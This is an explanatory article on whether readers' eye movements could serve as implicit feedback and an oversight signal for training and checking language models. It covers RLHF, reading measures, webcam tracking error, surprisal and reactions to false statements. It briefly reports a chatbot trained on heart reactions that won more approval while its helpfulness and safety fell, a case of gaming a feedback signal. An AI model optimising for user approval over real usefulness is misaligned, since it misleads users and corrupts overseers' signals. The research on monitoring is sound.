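# Human gaze during reading as an oversight signal for AI-generated text

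## Gaze as implicit feedback on AI-generated text

Eye tracking records where a person looks from moment to moment. Psychologists have long used it to study reading, because readers' eyes pause, jump ahead and sometimes go back, in patterns that vary with the text and the person. In the 2020s researchers began to propose using these recordings as feedback for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models learn partly from people's judgements of their answers, and those judgements are slow and costly to collect. If eye movements revealed what a reader thought of an answer, developers could use them to train the model or catch its mistakes without asking the reader for a judgement.

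### How human judgement trains a language model

A language model first learns to continue text by training on a huge body of writing. This makes it fluent, but a fluent continuation of a question may not answer it. The usual remedy is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) breaks into three steps. Developers first train a model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect human preferences and fit a second model, the reward model, to them. Finally, they adjust the first model until its answers score well with the reward model.

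The preferences usually come as preference pairs: two responses to one prompt, with a label saying which one a person preferred. Comparisons suit people, who find it far easier to tell a better answer from a worse one than to write a good one. The reward model is typically a language model with a changed output layer, so that it returns a single number, the score $r$, for a prompt and a response. The Bradley-Terry formula connects scores to choices. It gives the probability that a person prefers response A to response B:

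$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

The predicted probability that one response is preferred over another depends only on the difference between their scores. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair is $-\log P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected})$, which is 0.31 when the chosen response scores 1 higher than the rejected one and 1.31 when it scores 1 lower.

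Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) removed the separate reward model in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Their method, DPO, keeps the formula but replaces the score with $\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$, which measures how much more probable response $y$ to prompt $x$ is under the model being trained than under a frozen reference model, scaled by a constant $\beta$. Training then makes preferred responses more likely relative to rejected ones, with the largest updates for pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order.

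In both methods, the label is the only information that training receives from the person. The mathematics is the same whether the label came from a considered choice, a mouse click or an eye movement, and a wrong label changes the model as much as a right one.

### Why implicit feedback attracts researchers

Explicit feedback is a judgement that someone gives on purpose, such as a rating or a choice. Implicit feedback is behaviour that a system records while the person is doing something else, and that somebody later interprets as a judgement.

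Ordinary users rarely give explicit feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that users attach a heart to about 0.1% of the messages from Meta's chatbot. The paper classes these hearts as implicit signals, although users tap them on purpose. *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier author's figure that 1–3% of users are willing to rate answers, and adds that those who do tend towards extreme opinions.

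Search engines got around the same shortage by recording what users do. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025), in its remedies ruling in the antitrust case against Google, described how the company counts the clicks a page receives for a given query and uses such counts to build ranking signals. Passages of the ruling quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *New Court Docs* also mention how long a user hovers over a link and how quickly the user clicks back. The court called this data "the raw material that Google uses to improve search services".

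Eye tracking has already been used to check how well clicks work as implicit feedback. For *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005) tracked students' eye movements during Google searches. The students looked at the first two results about equally often but clicked far more on the first. Secretly reordering the results showed that both relevance and trust in Google's ranking influenced clicks. A click is therefore weak evidence about a page in isolation, though comparisons drawn from clicks (this result over that one) agreed reasonably well with human judges. The paper also reviews conflicting findings on reading time, the closest precursor to a gaze signal. Longer reading times were associated with interest in studies of news reading and web browsing, but in a study of document retrieval, reading time did not indicate relevance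 and varied with the person and the task.

Chatbot users seldom follow the links in an answer, so developers have few clicks to learn from and have turned to other implicit feedback. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes mining programmers' replies to a coding assistant: a programmer who accepts the result and moves on to a new requirement has implicitly approved it, and one who rephrases the same requirement has implicitly rejected it. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) found feedback in more than half of users' messages late in long conversations, but it was less useful for training than they had hoped. Using the content of complaints helped on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones, and some of the praise came from users who had just received a harmful answer they had asked for.

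Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe a more general difficulty in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*. Let $Y^*$ be 1 if the user likes a response and 0 otherwise, and let $A$ be 1 if the user is disposed to act on it, for instance by copying it, and 0 otherwise. The log records only the product, $Y = Y^* \cdot A$. In this model, users copy only responses they like, but they may also like a response and have no reason to copy it. The chance of that differs between a factual question and a friendly chat.

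Gaze looks attractive as feedback because an eye tracker collects data on every response that someone reads, whether or not they like it. But gaze doesn't show whether the reader's reaction is positive or negative. Copying a response suggests approval, whereas a long look may mean interest, confusion or disbelief.

Two papers argue for using gaze as implicit feedback. Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues (2024), in *Seeing Eye to AI*, propose eye-movement measures as an extra input to the reward model. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, recorded mouse movements and webcam-tracked gaze from paid online workers who questioned chatbots and rated the answers. Chang and colleagues expect future assistants to use gaze, facial expression and gesture routinely. Gaze may avoid the biases of questionnaires, but it has its own. When Chang and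 colleagues showed two responses side by side, people read the left one faster than the right, and they focused on different parts of the text depending on which side it was on. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that eye tracking, unlike questionnaires and annotation, "does not suffer from human biases".

### What the proposal depends on

Between a reader's opinion and a better model lie five steps.

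1. The text affects the reader's eyes, and does so differently according to what the reader makes of it. Much else moves the eyes too, including the length of the text and its place on the screen.
2. A tracker records the eyes as a stream of screen coordinates with times. Chang and colleagues logged a position roughly every tenth of a second. A fixation, the pause during which the eyes take in text, lasts about 200 to 300 milliseconds, so their webcams caught each one two or three times.
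3. Software turns the stream into measures. As Jakobi, Reich and colleagues (2026), in *Eye-Tracking-while-Reading*, explain, it groups the samples into fixations and jumps, assigns these to words, and computes quantities such as the time spent on a word or the number of regressions, which are jumps back to earlier text. Different algorithms and thresholds can place the start and end of the same fixation quite differently.
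4. A classifier infers the judgement from the measures. Somebody has to teach it which patterns go with approval, and that takes readers who also say what they think. Explicit feedback becomes rarer under this scheme but does not disappear.
5. The inferred judgements become preference labels, and a language model learns from them. Because the classifier needs gaze as its input, every new round of training needs people to read newly generated responses.

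A classifier can't recover information lost at an earlier step, such as a backward glance that the camera missed. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues skip the first two steps by using a model to predict gaze from the text, so their signal doesn't record how anyone read the responses.

### Three questions that run together

A claim such as "eye movements improve a reward model" can be based on the answer to any of three separate questions, and a positive answer to one does not answer the other two.

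To test whether gaze reveals a reader's judgement, researchers record people's eye movements, ask for their opinions, and measure how well the eye movements predict those opinions.

Even if gaze revealed readers' opinions perfectly, those opinions could still be wrong. Lambert points out that the chosen answer in a preference pair is often not correct, only better than the alternative. Training a model to please users can also make it serve them less well. When Han and colleagues gave heart reactions a large weight in training, users gave 28% more of them, but the model's scores for helpfulness and safety fell. When this training went too far, the model kept signing off with "Bye! Sending Love!"

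Errors at the two stages compound. Suppose gaze identifies the reader's preferred response in 64% of pairs, and the reader prefers the correct response in 80%. If the errors are independent, gaze points to the correct response in 0.64 × 0.80 + 0.36 × 0.20, or about 58% of pairs.

*Does gaze add anything to what the text already shows?* A developer always has the text. If readers like long answers and also spend longer on them, gaze will predict preference, and so will a word count, at no cost. Information theory has an exact expression for what remains. Write $J$ for the judgement, $G$ for the gaze record and $T$ for the text, meaning the prompt and the responses. The conditional information is

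$$I(J;G \mid T) = H(J \mid T) - H(J \mid G, T)$$

where $H$ is uncertainty, counted in bits. In words: how much less uncertain about the judgement is someone who has both the text and the gaze than someone who has the text alone? Suppose the text leaves the odds at 55 to 45 in every pair, and the gaze record moves them to 64 to 36, one way or the other. Uncertainty then drops from 0.993 bits to 0.943, a gain of 0.05 bits. An outright statement of preference would have supplied all 0.993.

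The quantity can be above zero because readers differ. Two people may read the same pair and choose differently, and their gaze may contain information about which of them is reading that the text lacks. If a fixed program predicts gaze from the text, the quantity is exactly zero, because $G$ is then a function of $T$. Predicted gaze may still help a reward model in practice by providing a useful summary that the model would otherwise need more data to learn, but it contains no information about the particular reader.

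Nobody can compute $H(J \mid T)$ exactly for real text, so researchers estimate it with the best text-only model they have. If that model is weak, gaze looks more informative than it is.

### Measures of signal strength

**Accuracy** is the share of cases that a method gets right. For preference pairs, it is called preference accuracy, and guessing scores 50% on average. Small samples can be misleading, since guessing gets 55 or more of 100 pairs right nearly one time in five. A result also has to beat a text-only baseline. If people prefer the longer response in 60% of pairs, a gaze method that scores 62% is 12 points above chance but only 2 points above always picking the longer response. In the study by Chang and colleagues, text-only reward models reached about 55% and a classifier with gaze and mouse features reached 64%, a gain of about 9 points, and part of that gain comes from the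 mouse features. A score of 100% is not realistic, because people disagree about which option is better. In a study by Joachims and colleagues, human judges agreed on which of two search results looked more promising in 89.5% of the cases where both had a preference.

**Cohen's d** expresses the difference between two averages in units of the ordinary spread of the data:

$$d = \frac{\text{mean}_1 - \text{mean}_2}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

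If readers spend an average of 260 milliseconds on a word in a false sentence and 250 on the same word in a true one, with a standard deviation of 50, then $d$ = 10/50 = 0.2. This is conventionally considered a small effect, with 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

**The area under the ROC curve** measures how well a score separates two groups across all cut-offs. The curve plots the share of one group correctly flagged against the share of the other wrongly flagged as the cut-off moves. The area equals the probability that a random member of the first group scores higher than a random member of the second, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. If readers spent 9 and 4 seconds on two responses they liked, and 6 and 2 seconds on two they disliked, the liked response has the longer time in three of the four possible pairs (9 against 6, 9 against 2, 4 against 2), so the area is 0.75.

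The three measures translate into one another if both groups follow bell curves of equal width and are equally common:

| Cohen's d | Area under the ROC curve | Best accuracy from one measurement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.56 | 54% |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 60% |
| 0.8 | 0.71 | 66% |
| 2.0 | 0.92 | 84% |

Even with an effect that psychologists call large, a judgment based on a single measurement is thus wrong about a third of the time. The value of $d$ also depends on which standard deviation is used. Averaging 25 independent measurements reduces the standard deviation from 50 milliseconds to 10, so the same 10-millisecond difference gives a $d$ of 1.0 instead of 0.2, although a single look at one word is no more informative than before.

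## How eye movements in reading are measured, and what drives them

During reading, the eyes alternate between fixations, when they are nearly still, and fast jumps called saccades. Rayner (2009), in *Eye movements and attention in reading, scene perception, and visual search*, puts the average fixation in silent reading at 225 to 250 milliseconds. The average saccade covers seven to nine letters and takes about 30 milliseconds. Readers take in text only during fixations, because the visual system suppresses its input during saccades. Individual fixations can be as short as 50 milliseconds or as long as 600, and individual saccades can cover as few as one letter or as many as twenty.

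About 10 to 15% of a skilled reader's saccades are regressions, which go back to earlier text. Most go back to the previous word. Longer regressions become more common when the text is hard or the reader is struggling to understand it. Software has to distinguish regressions from the sweep to the start of the next line, which also runs from right to left.

Readers skip many words. They fixate about 85% of content words, such as nouns and verbs, but only about 35% of function words, such as "the" and "of". Much of this difference comes from word length. Readers fixate words of two or three letters about a quarter of the time, and they almost always fixate words of eight letters or more.

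Skipping is possible because people see more than the word they are looking at. To measure how much more, experimenters track the eyes and show normal text only in a window that moves with them, replacing the letters on the rest of the line. They shrink the window until reading slows down. For English, the useful region, or perceptual span, reaches from three or four letters left of the fixated point to 14 or 15 letters right of it. In Hebrew, which is read from right to left, the span extends further left than right. Readers get nothing useful from the line below. When they can see only the fixated word and the next one, with similar-looking letters everywhere else, they read only about 10% slower and don't notice anything odd. A recorded gaze position therefore marks a point inside a region of two or three words.

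### From a scanpath to reading measures

A scanpath is the ordered sequence of fixations on a text. Take the invented sentence "When the cook stirred the soup boiled over." Many readers will first take "the soup" to be what the cook stirred, and discover at "boiled" that it begins a new clause. Psycholinguists call this a garden-path sentence, since it leads the reader down a wrong path. One reader's scanpath might look like this, with durations in milliseconds:

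When (200) → cook (220) → stirred (240) → soup (230) → boiled (260) → boiled (180) → stirred (250) → soup (210) → boiled (190) → over (220)

For "boiled", the first fixation duration is 260. Gaze duration, also called first-pass reading time, is the sum of the fixations on the word before the eyes first leave it (260 + 180 = 440). Go-past time is the sum of all fixations from the first landing on the word until the eyes move beyond it, including rereading (260 + 180 + 250 + 210 + 190 = 1,090). Total reading time is the sum of all fixations on the word itself (260 + 180 + 190 = 630).

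| Measure | stirred | soup | boiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| First fixation duration (ms) | 240 | 230 | 260 |
| Gaze duration (ms) | 240 | 230 | 440 |
| Go-past time (ms) | 240 | 230 | 1,090 |
| Total reading time (ms) | 490 | 440 | 630 |
| Regressions starting from the word | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The reader spent 460 milliseconds rereading "stirred" and "soup". Go-past time counts those milliseconds toward "boiled", where the problem became apparent, while total reading time counts them toward the reread words. An analyst would therefore use go-past time to find where a reader became suspicious and total reading time to find which words the reader suspected.

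The average reading time per word also depends on whether skipped words are counted. If a reader fixates six of eight words for a total of 2,200 milliseconds, the average is 275 milliseconds with the skipped words included and 367 without them. Published averages use both methods.

### Where error enters the recording

Laboratory eye trackers shine infrared light on the eye and film it with a fast camera. Software computes the angle of the eye from the positions of the pupil and the light's reflection on the cornea. The reader looks at dots in known places to calibrate the software, which can then convert the angle into a point on the screen. Researchers state the tracker's error in degrees of visual angle. At a viewing distance of 60 centimetres, one degree covers about one centimetre of screen, or roughly three letters of 20-point type.

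*Webcams can be used to study eye movements during reading* (Serrano-Carot, Angele and colleagues, 2026) reviews the error of several systems. *Webcam eye tracking close to laboratory standards* compares a newer webcam system with a laboratory tracker on the same task, looking at targets on a grid.

| Device | Average error | Letters of 20-point type | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| EyeLink Portable Duo (laboratory) | 0.44–0.50° | 1.3–1.5 | Serrano-Carot and colleagues |
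| EyeLink 1000 (laboratory), grid task | 0.91° | 2.7 | *Webcam eye tracking close to laboratory standards* |
| Newer webcam system, grid task | 1.45° | 4.3 | *Webcam eye tracking close to laboratory standards* |
| Webcam video, analysed later by a neural network | 2.4° | 7 | Serrano-Carot and colleagues |
| WebGazer, a webcam tracker that runs in the browser | 4.17° | 12 | Serrano-Carot and colleagues |

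One EyeLink figure is twice the other, probably because of differences in the tests more than in the cameras, so it is safest to compare trackers on the same test. On the grid, the webcam's error was 1.6 times the laboratory tracker's. The most accurate design is the older dual-Purkinje tracker, which follows reflections from the cornea and the back of the lens. *Online eye tracking and real-time sentence processing* gives its accuracy as 0.016°.

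An error of 12 letters makes word-level measures meaningless. In the invented sentence, the gap after "stirred" is 12 letters to the left of "boiled", so WebGazer could record a regression that never took place. Vertically, four degrees is about four centimetres, or several lines of ordinary text. Serrano-Carot and colleagues calculate that an experimenter would have to enlarge the type until only 18 characters fitted on a line to bring WebGazer's error down to 1.4 letters. Webcams do better with large regions, and WebGazer studies tend to succeed when they only need to identify which half or quarter of the screen a person is looking at. A webcam study such as that of Chang and colleagues can therefore identify which of two responses a person was reading more reliably than which word made the person hesitate.

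Sampling rate is separate from accuracy. A 60 Hz device records the eye's position 60 times a second, which gives about 14 samples during an average fixation but only one or two during a saccade. Capturing the eye's full speed profile would take about 148 Hz. But fixation times can be measured surprisingly well at low rates. Angele and colleagues deleted samples from laboratory recordings until only about 31 per second remained, and still found that readers spend longer on rare words. Those recordings kept their laboratory accuracy, so the result doesn't support using imprecise cameras. Chang and colleagues also logged positions at only about a third of the lowest rate Angele and colleagues tested.

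Gaze is hard to track accurately on longer texts, even in the laboratory. For *EMTeC* (2024), Bolliger, Haller and colleagues recorded 107 people reading AI-generated passages, with their heads on a chin rest and a tracker that took 2,000 samples a second. Calibration error was under half a degree, but the recorded positions still drifted up or down over time, by different amounts in different parts of the screen, and software assigned many fixations to the wrong line. The researchers corrected these by hand. They also deleted the glances of readers who looked over the page before starting, because when someone looks at the middle of a passage and then returns to the top, every word in between gets a first-pass time of zero. An assistant that tracked ordinary users would face the same drift on every long answer, with nobody to correct it.

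Jakobi and colleagues describe some algorithms that find fixations by detecting consecutive samples within a small area, and others that detect the high speeds that mark a saccade. Software usually assigns each fixation to the nearest word. Even with a perfect tracker, some of these assignments would be wrong, because a saccade sometimes falls short and lands on the end of the previous word while the reader's attention is already on the intended one.

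### The eye-mind assumption

Researchers treat reading times as evidence about thought partly because of two assumptions from Just and Carpenter (1980). The immediacy assumption is that readers try to interpret each word as soon as they see it, even at the risk of guessing wrong. The eye-mind assumption is that their eyes stay on a word for as long as they are processing it. If both held exactly, gaze duration would equal processing time.

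The time the eyes spend on a word only roughly matches the time spent processing it, because processing starts before the eyes arrive and can continue after they leave. To measure the benefit of starting early, experimenters show a different string of letters in place of a word and swap in the real word during the saccade towards it. Readers then look at the word for 30 to 50 milliseconds longer than when they could preview it. In an effect called spillover, a difficult word also lengthens the fixation on the next one.

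Skipped words are the clearest exception, because people read them even though their reading time is zero. According to Rayner, readers identify a skipped word mostly during the fixation before the skip, and partly during the one after. In the invented scanpath, the reader probably spent some of the 240 milliseconds on "stirred" identifying the skipped "the" that follows it.

Timing limits what a single fixation can reveal. People need about 175 to 200 milliseconds to plan and start a saccade, so if a fixation lasts 225 to 250 milliseconds, planning must often begin within the first 25 to 75. Readers can still delay a saccade. In one of Rayner's experiments, withholding the text at the start of a fixation lengthened most fixations by a matching amount. But a reader's considered opinion of a sentence has little time to influence the first fixation on a word, and is more likely to affect the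 eye movements that follow.

The assumption also fails when a reader's mind wanders, because their eyes keep moving along the lines and the recorded fixation times reflect little or no comprehension. Paape (2026) built a statistical model of garden-path reading that allows for a share of trials in which the reader was not paying attention. Accounting for those trials gave more realistic estimates of how much difficulty garden-path sentences cause attentive readers. Inattention may be detectable, since Serrano-Carot and colleagues cite a study in which webcam gaze predicted episodes of mind wandering. This matters for feedback on AI text because a quick, smooth reading may come from someone who found nothing wrong or from someone who was not paying attention.

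### What makes people look longer

Word length has a large effect on how long readers spend on a word, in large part because they often skip short ones. They fixate a two- or three-letter word a quarter of the time, so at 225 to 250 milliseconds per fixation they spend about 60 milliseconds on it on average. An eight-letter word gets at least one fixation nearly every time, and often two, so readers spend at least 165 milliseconds longer on it on average. Some of this difference has other causes, since short words also tend to be common and easy to guess.

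Readers also look longer at rare words than at common ones. Angele and colleagues found that first fixations were 5 to 10 milliseconds longer on rare words, and gaze durations 35 to 45 milliseconds longer. The larger increase in gaze duration suggests that readers spend much of the extra time looking at the rare word again before moving on.

Predictability depends on the context. Its standard measure is surprisal, the negative logarithm of a word's probability given the words before it:

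$$s(w_t) = -\log_2 P(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

Surprisal calculated with base 2 is measured in bits. A word with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a word with a probability of 1 in 1,024 has 10. Smith and Levy (2013) found that reading time rises linearly with surprisal, so halving a word's probability adds the same number of milliseconds whether it falls from 50% to 25% or from 0.2% to 0.1%. The slope varies with the measure. *Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing difficulty* (Timkey, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses 12.4 milliseconds per bit as an optimistic upper figure for go-past time on occasions when the reader looked back. At that rate, making a word ten times less probable adds about 41 milliseconds.

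Surprisal is calculated from a language model's word probabilities, and what is predictable to a model can differ from what is predictable to a person. *The Effect of Surprisal on Reading Times in Information Seeking* (Gruteke Klein, Meiri and colleagues, 2024) examined people reading a text for the second time. Surprisal computed without the first reading still predicted how long they spent on each word. When the researchers included the earlier copy of the text in the model's input, surprisal fell to nearly zero and no longer predicted reading times. The readers had evidently not memorised the exact wording, which the model could retrieve from its input.

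Reading time also varies more between readers than between most words. Rayner, Slattery and Bélanger, in *Eye movements, the perceptual span, and reading speed*, compared fast readers, at about 330 words a minute, with slow readers, at about 200. This works out to 182 and 300 milliseconds a word, a difference roughly three times the effect of word frequency on gaze duration. The fast readers also had a larger perceptual span. Beginners and people with dyslexia make longer fixations, shorter saccades and more regressions, and a hard-to-read font has the same effects on everyone. A long reading time is therefore of little use without data on how the same person reads other text in the same layout.

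### Rereading and the limits of next-word prediction

Garden-path sentences test how far predictability can explain reading times, because the word that reveals the true structure is also unexpected. Huang, Arehalli and colleagues (2024), in *Large-scale benchmark yields no evidence that language model surprisal explains syntactic disambiguation*, found that the word's surprisal alone did not explain why readers slow down. Their participants pressed a button to reveal each word, a method that doesn't separate the first reading of a word from later reconsideration. Timkey and colleagues later tracked the eyes of 368 people reading the same sentences.

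One of their sentences begins "Because the suspect changed the file deserves further investigation". The control version has a comma after "changed", which removes the ambiguity. Participants also read 40 ordinary sentences from news, magazines and fiction. The researchers took surprisal estimates from 409 language models or versions of them. For each one, they used the ordinary sentences to fit a formula that predicted eye movements from surprisal and from a word's length, frequency and position. They then applied the formula to the difficult sentences, where it should also work if surprisal fully explains the difficulty.

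The table shows how much the ambiguous version increased each measure, averaged over three kinds of garden path, next to the best prediction from any of the selected models. Forward reading time is the time spent on a word when the eyes next moved right. Go-past time here covers only the occasions when the eyes went back.

| Measure | At the revealing word: readers | Best prediction | At the next word: readers | Best prediction |
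|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward reading time | 17 ms | 12 ms | 16 ms | 12 ms |
| Rate of regressions | +92% | +8% | +102% | +21% |
| Go-past time | 313 ms | 29 ms | 584 ms | 29 ms |

When readers kept moving forward, surprisal predicted the delay about right, but it explained almost nothing about regressions, in which readers go back to earlier text. The pause before a regression was 51 milliseconds longer in ambiguous sentences, while surprisal predicted a difference of only 6. Its accuracy therefore depended on whether reading continued or broke off, which doesn't quite match the distinction between early and late measures.

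No formula that predicts reading time from surprisal alone would close the gap. Timkey and colleagues compared words that had similar surprisal under GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, ranging from 12 to 15 bits. Go-past time was 802 milliseconds in ordinary sentences and 1,840 in ambiguous ones. Larger models trained on more text predicted smaller garden-path effects and fitted human reading times worse. To predict even the low end of the slowdown at the next word, surprisal would have to differ by about 34 bits between the ambiguous and control versions, but the most surprising word in the test sentences had 25 bits.

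In *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects*, Yoshida, Isono and colleagues (2026) showed that a neural language model's probabilities can account for both garden-path effects and ordinary reading times, so the failure is not inevitable. They ask what evidence could then count against surprisal theory. Their result weakens the conclusion that rereading needs a mechanism other than prediction. It matters less for using gaze as feedback, where the comparison is with the probabilities that ordinary language models assign.

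By that comparison, rereading is a more promising source of information that a language model lacks. On average, the time readers spend on a word before moving on adds little to what the model's own probabilities provide. Regressions can also help locate a problem, because when the end of a sentence suggests that an earlier word was a mistake, readers tend to look back to where the mistake most likely is.

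However, the average disruption caused by a garden path is still a property of the text, so only a reader's departure from that average, such as whether this person went back on this occasion, can add information. Timkey and colleagues think that large disruptions arise only on some readings of a sentence, which leaves room for such differences. But a regression shows that something interrupted the reader, which need not be an error, since the garden-path sentences that interrupted these readers were grammatical. The next section considers whether false statements leave a trace of their own.

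The effects are also hard to detect in individual readers. Even with 368 readers, the 95% interval for the 17-millisecond delay ran from 6 to 27 milliseconds. Each participant read only four sentences of each type, and the researchers doubt that eye tracking can give much more precise estimates without many times more participants. Go-past effects are far larger, but they come from sentences written to confuse readers, which are rare in normal prose.

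### How people read AI-written text

AI-written prose differs from human prose in several properties that affect reading time. Cekini, Biondi and colleagues (2026), in *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing*, had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra rewrite 496 news articles with the same facts in new words. The rewrites used longer words (5.25 letters on average, against 4.95 in the originals) and rarer words, both of which slow readers down. The text was also more predictable, with 6.5% lower surprisal, which speeds readers up.

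The net effect on predicted reading time was tiny: 233.4 milliseconds per word for the rewrites and 229.9 for the originals. Because the rewrites were 2.7% shorter, the predicted time for a whole article fell by 1.2%. The predictions came from a gaze model trained on earlier recordings of people reading human-written text, and nobody read the articles for this comparison. When Cekini and colleagues tested the model on passages with recorded times, it was off by an average of 15 to 16 milliseconds per word, more than four times the difference they report. Random errors largely cancel over 496 pairs, but a consistent error in predictions for AI prose would not, and the model's training data included no recordings of people reading AI prose.

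Few studies have recorded eye movements to compare how people read AI-generated and human-written text. In a 2025 experiment, 13 people read passages of both kinds, and their fixations differed significantly between the two. Fixations also differed between authors, so the difference may reflect an author's style more than whether a machine wrote the text. Thirteen readers are too few to separate the two explanations.

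EMTeC, by Bolliger and colleagues, is the largest set of eye-movement recordings on AI-generated text, but it has no human-written passages for comparison. Its 107 readers, who did not know that machines had written the texts, read passages of about 87 words from three small language models. Average total reading time per fixated word barely differed between models (325 to 328 milliseconds) or between methods of choosing each next word (323 to 331). It differed much more between kinds of text. Readers spent 273 milliseconds per fixated word on fiction and 404 on poetry, and they returned to 17% of the words in fiction and 33% of those in poems. Within the corpus, longer, rarer and more surprising words took more time to read, as they do in human prose.

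EMTeC's readers spent an average of about 226 milliseconds per word, counting skipped words as zero, compared with 193 and 200 for the two sets of human-written passages on which Cekini and colleagues tested their model. This gap of roughly 30 milliseconds is not evidence that people read AI text differently, because EMTeC's own averages on the same count range from about 176 for fiction to 298 for poetry, and the readers and page layouts also differed between the corpora.

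## Whether readers' eyes register false statements

Psychologists have mostly studied how readers react to sentences that make no sense or describe odd events. Only a few have tested sentences that make sense but are false, although many errors in AI-generated text are of this kind.

### Impossible and unlikely events

Rayner, Warren and colleagues (2004), in *The Effect of Plausibility on Eye Movements in Reading*, tracked 36 students as they read sentences like these:

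- "John used a knife to chop the large carrots for dinner" (ordinary)
- "John used an axe to chop the large carrots for dinner" (unlikely)
- "John used a pump to inflate the large carrots for dinner" (impossible)

The problem appears at "carrots". That word and its neighbours are the same in every version, so word length and frequency can't explain a difference in reading time. Other students rated how normal the sentences were on a five-point scale, averaging 4.8 for ordinary sentences, 2.9 for unlikely ones and 1.4 for impossible ones. The researchers asked the readers to read normally and mentioned only that some sentences might be "a little weird".

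| Measure | Ordinary | Unlikely | Impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| First fixation on "carrots" (ms) | 262 | 261 | 268 |
| Gaze duration on "carrots" (ms) | 286 | 289 | 306 |
| Go-past time on "carrots" (ms) | 297 | 310 | 332 |
| Total reading time on "carrots" (ms) | 297 | 312 | 390 |
| Go-past time on "for dinner" (ms) | 325 | 362 | 493 |
| Regressions from "for dinner" | 3% | 6% | 23% |

An impossible event added 20 milliseconds to gaze duration, because readers more often looked at the word a second time before leaving it. It did not reliably lengthen the first fixation. Most of the disruption came later, when readers went back from the end of the sentence in nearly a quarter of readings. The unlikely event had a much weaker effect. It added 13 milliseconds to go-past time on "carrots", which could be chance, and a statistically reliable 37 milliseconds on the following words.

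These figures average over ten sentences of each kind per reader. The 168-millisecond delay at "for dinner" in the impossible version has a Cohen's d of about 1.1, relative to how much the effect varied between readers, and the 37-millisecond delay in the unlikely version has a d of about 0.46. Measurements from a single sentence are far noisier. If most of the variation is from sentence to sentence, someone who picked the odd sentence out of two by its longer go-past time would be right about 64% of the time for an impossible event and 56% for an unlikely one.

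Part of the slowdown was also recorded on the wrong word. Fixations just to the left of "carrots" lasted 261 milliseconds in the impossible version and 236 in the others. Rayner and colleagues suspect that many of these fixations followed saccades that fell short of "carrots".

Warren and McConnell (2007) found an even earlier effect, according to the summary in *Effects of world knowledge on the prediction of upcoming verbs*. Participants read about a man who drained spaghetti with a strainer, dried it with a blow-dryer or blackmailed it with a photo. The blackmail sentence lengthened the first fixation on "spaghetti", while the blow-dryer sentence had a later effect. Warren and McConnell concluded that readers use their knowledge of what a verb can apply to before their other knowledge of the world. Isberner and Richter describe a competing explanation from Matsuki and colleagues (2011),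 who proposed that the timing depends on how typical the events in the comparison sentences are. An unlikely event may slow reading early if the ordinary version describes something very typical.

Implausible words are usually also unexpected, so surprisal could explain some of these effects. *Explaining away the impossible* reviews an experiment by Haeuser and Kray that separated the two. People pressed a key to reveal each part of a sentence, and they slowed down more for implausible endings than for endings that were unpredictable but plausible. The extra delay appeared only after the critical word. Implausibility therefore slows readers beyond the effect of an unexpected word, though the experiment doesn't show whether a modern language model's probabilities would already reflect that extra delay.

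The effect also has to be distinguishable from differences between readers. In *Does Reading-While-Listening Facilitate Reading in Older Adults*, young adults spent a total of 407 milliseconds on plausible words and 459 on implausible ones, while older adults spent 682 and 872. An older reader typically spends longer on a plausible word than a young reader does on an implausible one.

An unlikely event, such as somebody chopping carrots with an axe, may well have happened, and a false statement may describe something ordinary. Results for sentences about inflated carrots and blackmailed spaghetti are therefore weak evidence of how readers' eyes respond to a false statement that is plausible in context.

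### Errors that readers miss

Many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although they know that the Ark was Noah's. Erickson and Mattson described this semantic illusion, one of many, in 1981. Bohan (2007), in *Depth of Processing and Semantic Anomalies*, reports that nearly 90% of people said yes when asked whether a man can marry his widow's sister, although a man who has a widow is dead. Sanford, Leuthold and colleagues (2011), in *Anomalies at the Borderline of Awareness*, give the example of asking where to bury the survivors of an air crash.

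The wrong word in each case suits the general scene, since Moses belongs in a Bible story and survivors belong in a disaster. Bohan favours the explanation that readers accept this rough fit without fully retrieving the word's meaning or connecting it to the rest of the sentence.

Such errors can be used to test whether gaze reveals more than a reader could report. If the eyes reacted to these errors even when the reader overlooked them, a gaze-based monitor could catch what the reader missed. *Semantic anomalies at the borderline of consciousness* (Bohan and Sanford, 2008) found no such reaction. Eye movements were disrupted only when readers also reported the error.

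In Bohan's thesis, twenty-eight students read short passages, including one about a hijacked plane in which the authorities "negotiated with the scared and desperate hostages". People negotiate with hijackers, not hostages. In the control version, the authorities "communicated" with the hostages. Bohan told the students that their main task was to answer a question about each passage, but also warned them that some passages contained errors, gave the Moses question as an example, and asked them to knock on the table if they noticed one. They caught 49.7% of the errors. In a multiple-choice test afterwards, they all answered every question about the relevant facts correctly, so they had not missed the errors out of ignorance.

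| Measure | Error noticed | Error missed | No error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total reading time on the critical word (ms) | 718 | 443 | 558 |
| Go-past time on the rest of the sentence (ms) | 1,591 | 1,228 | 1,263 |
| Regressions from the rest of the sentence | 42% | 27% | 21% |
| Regressions into the words before the critical word | 63% | 40% | 46% |

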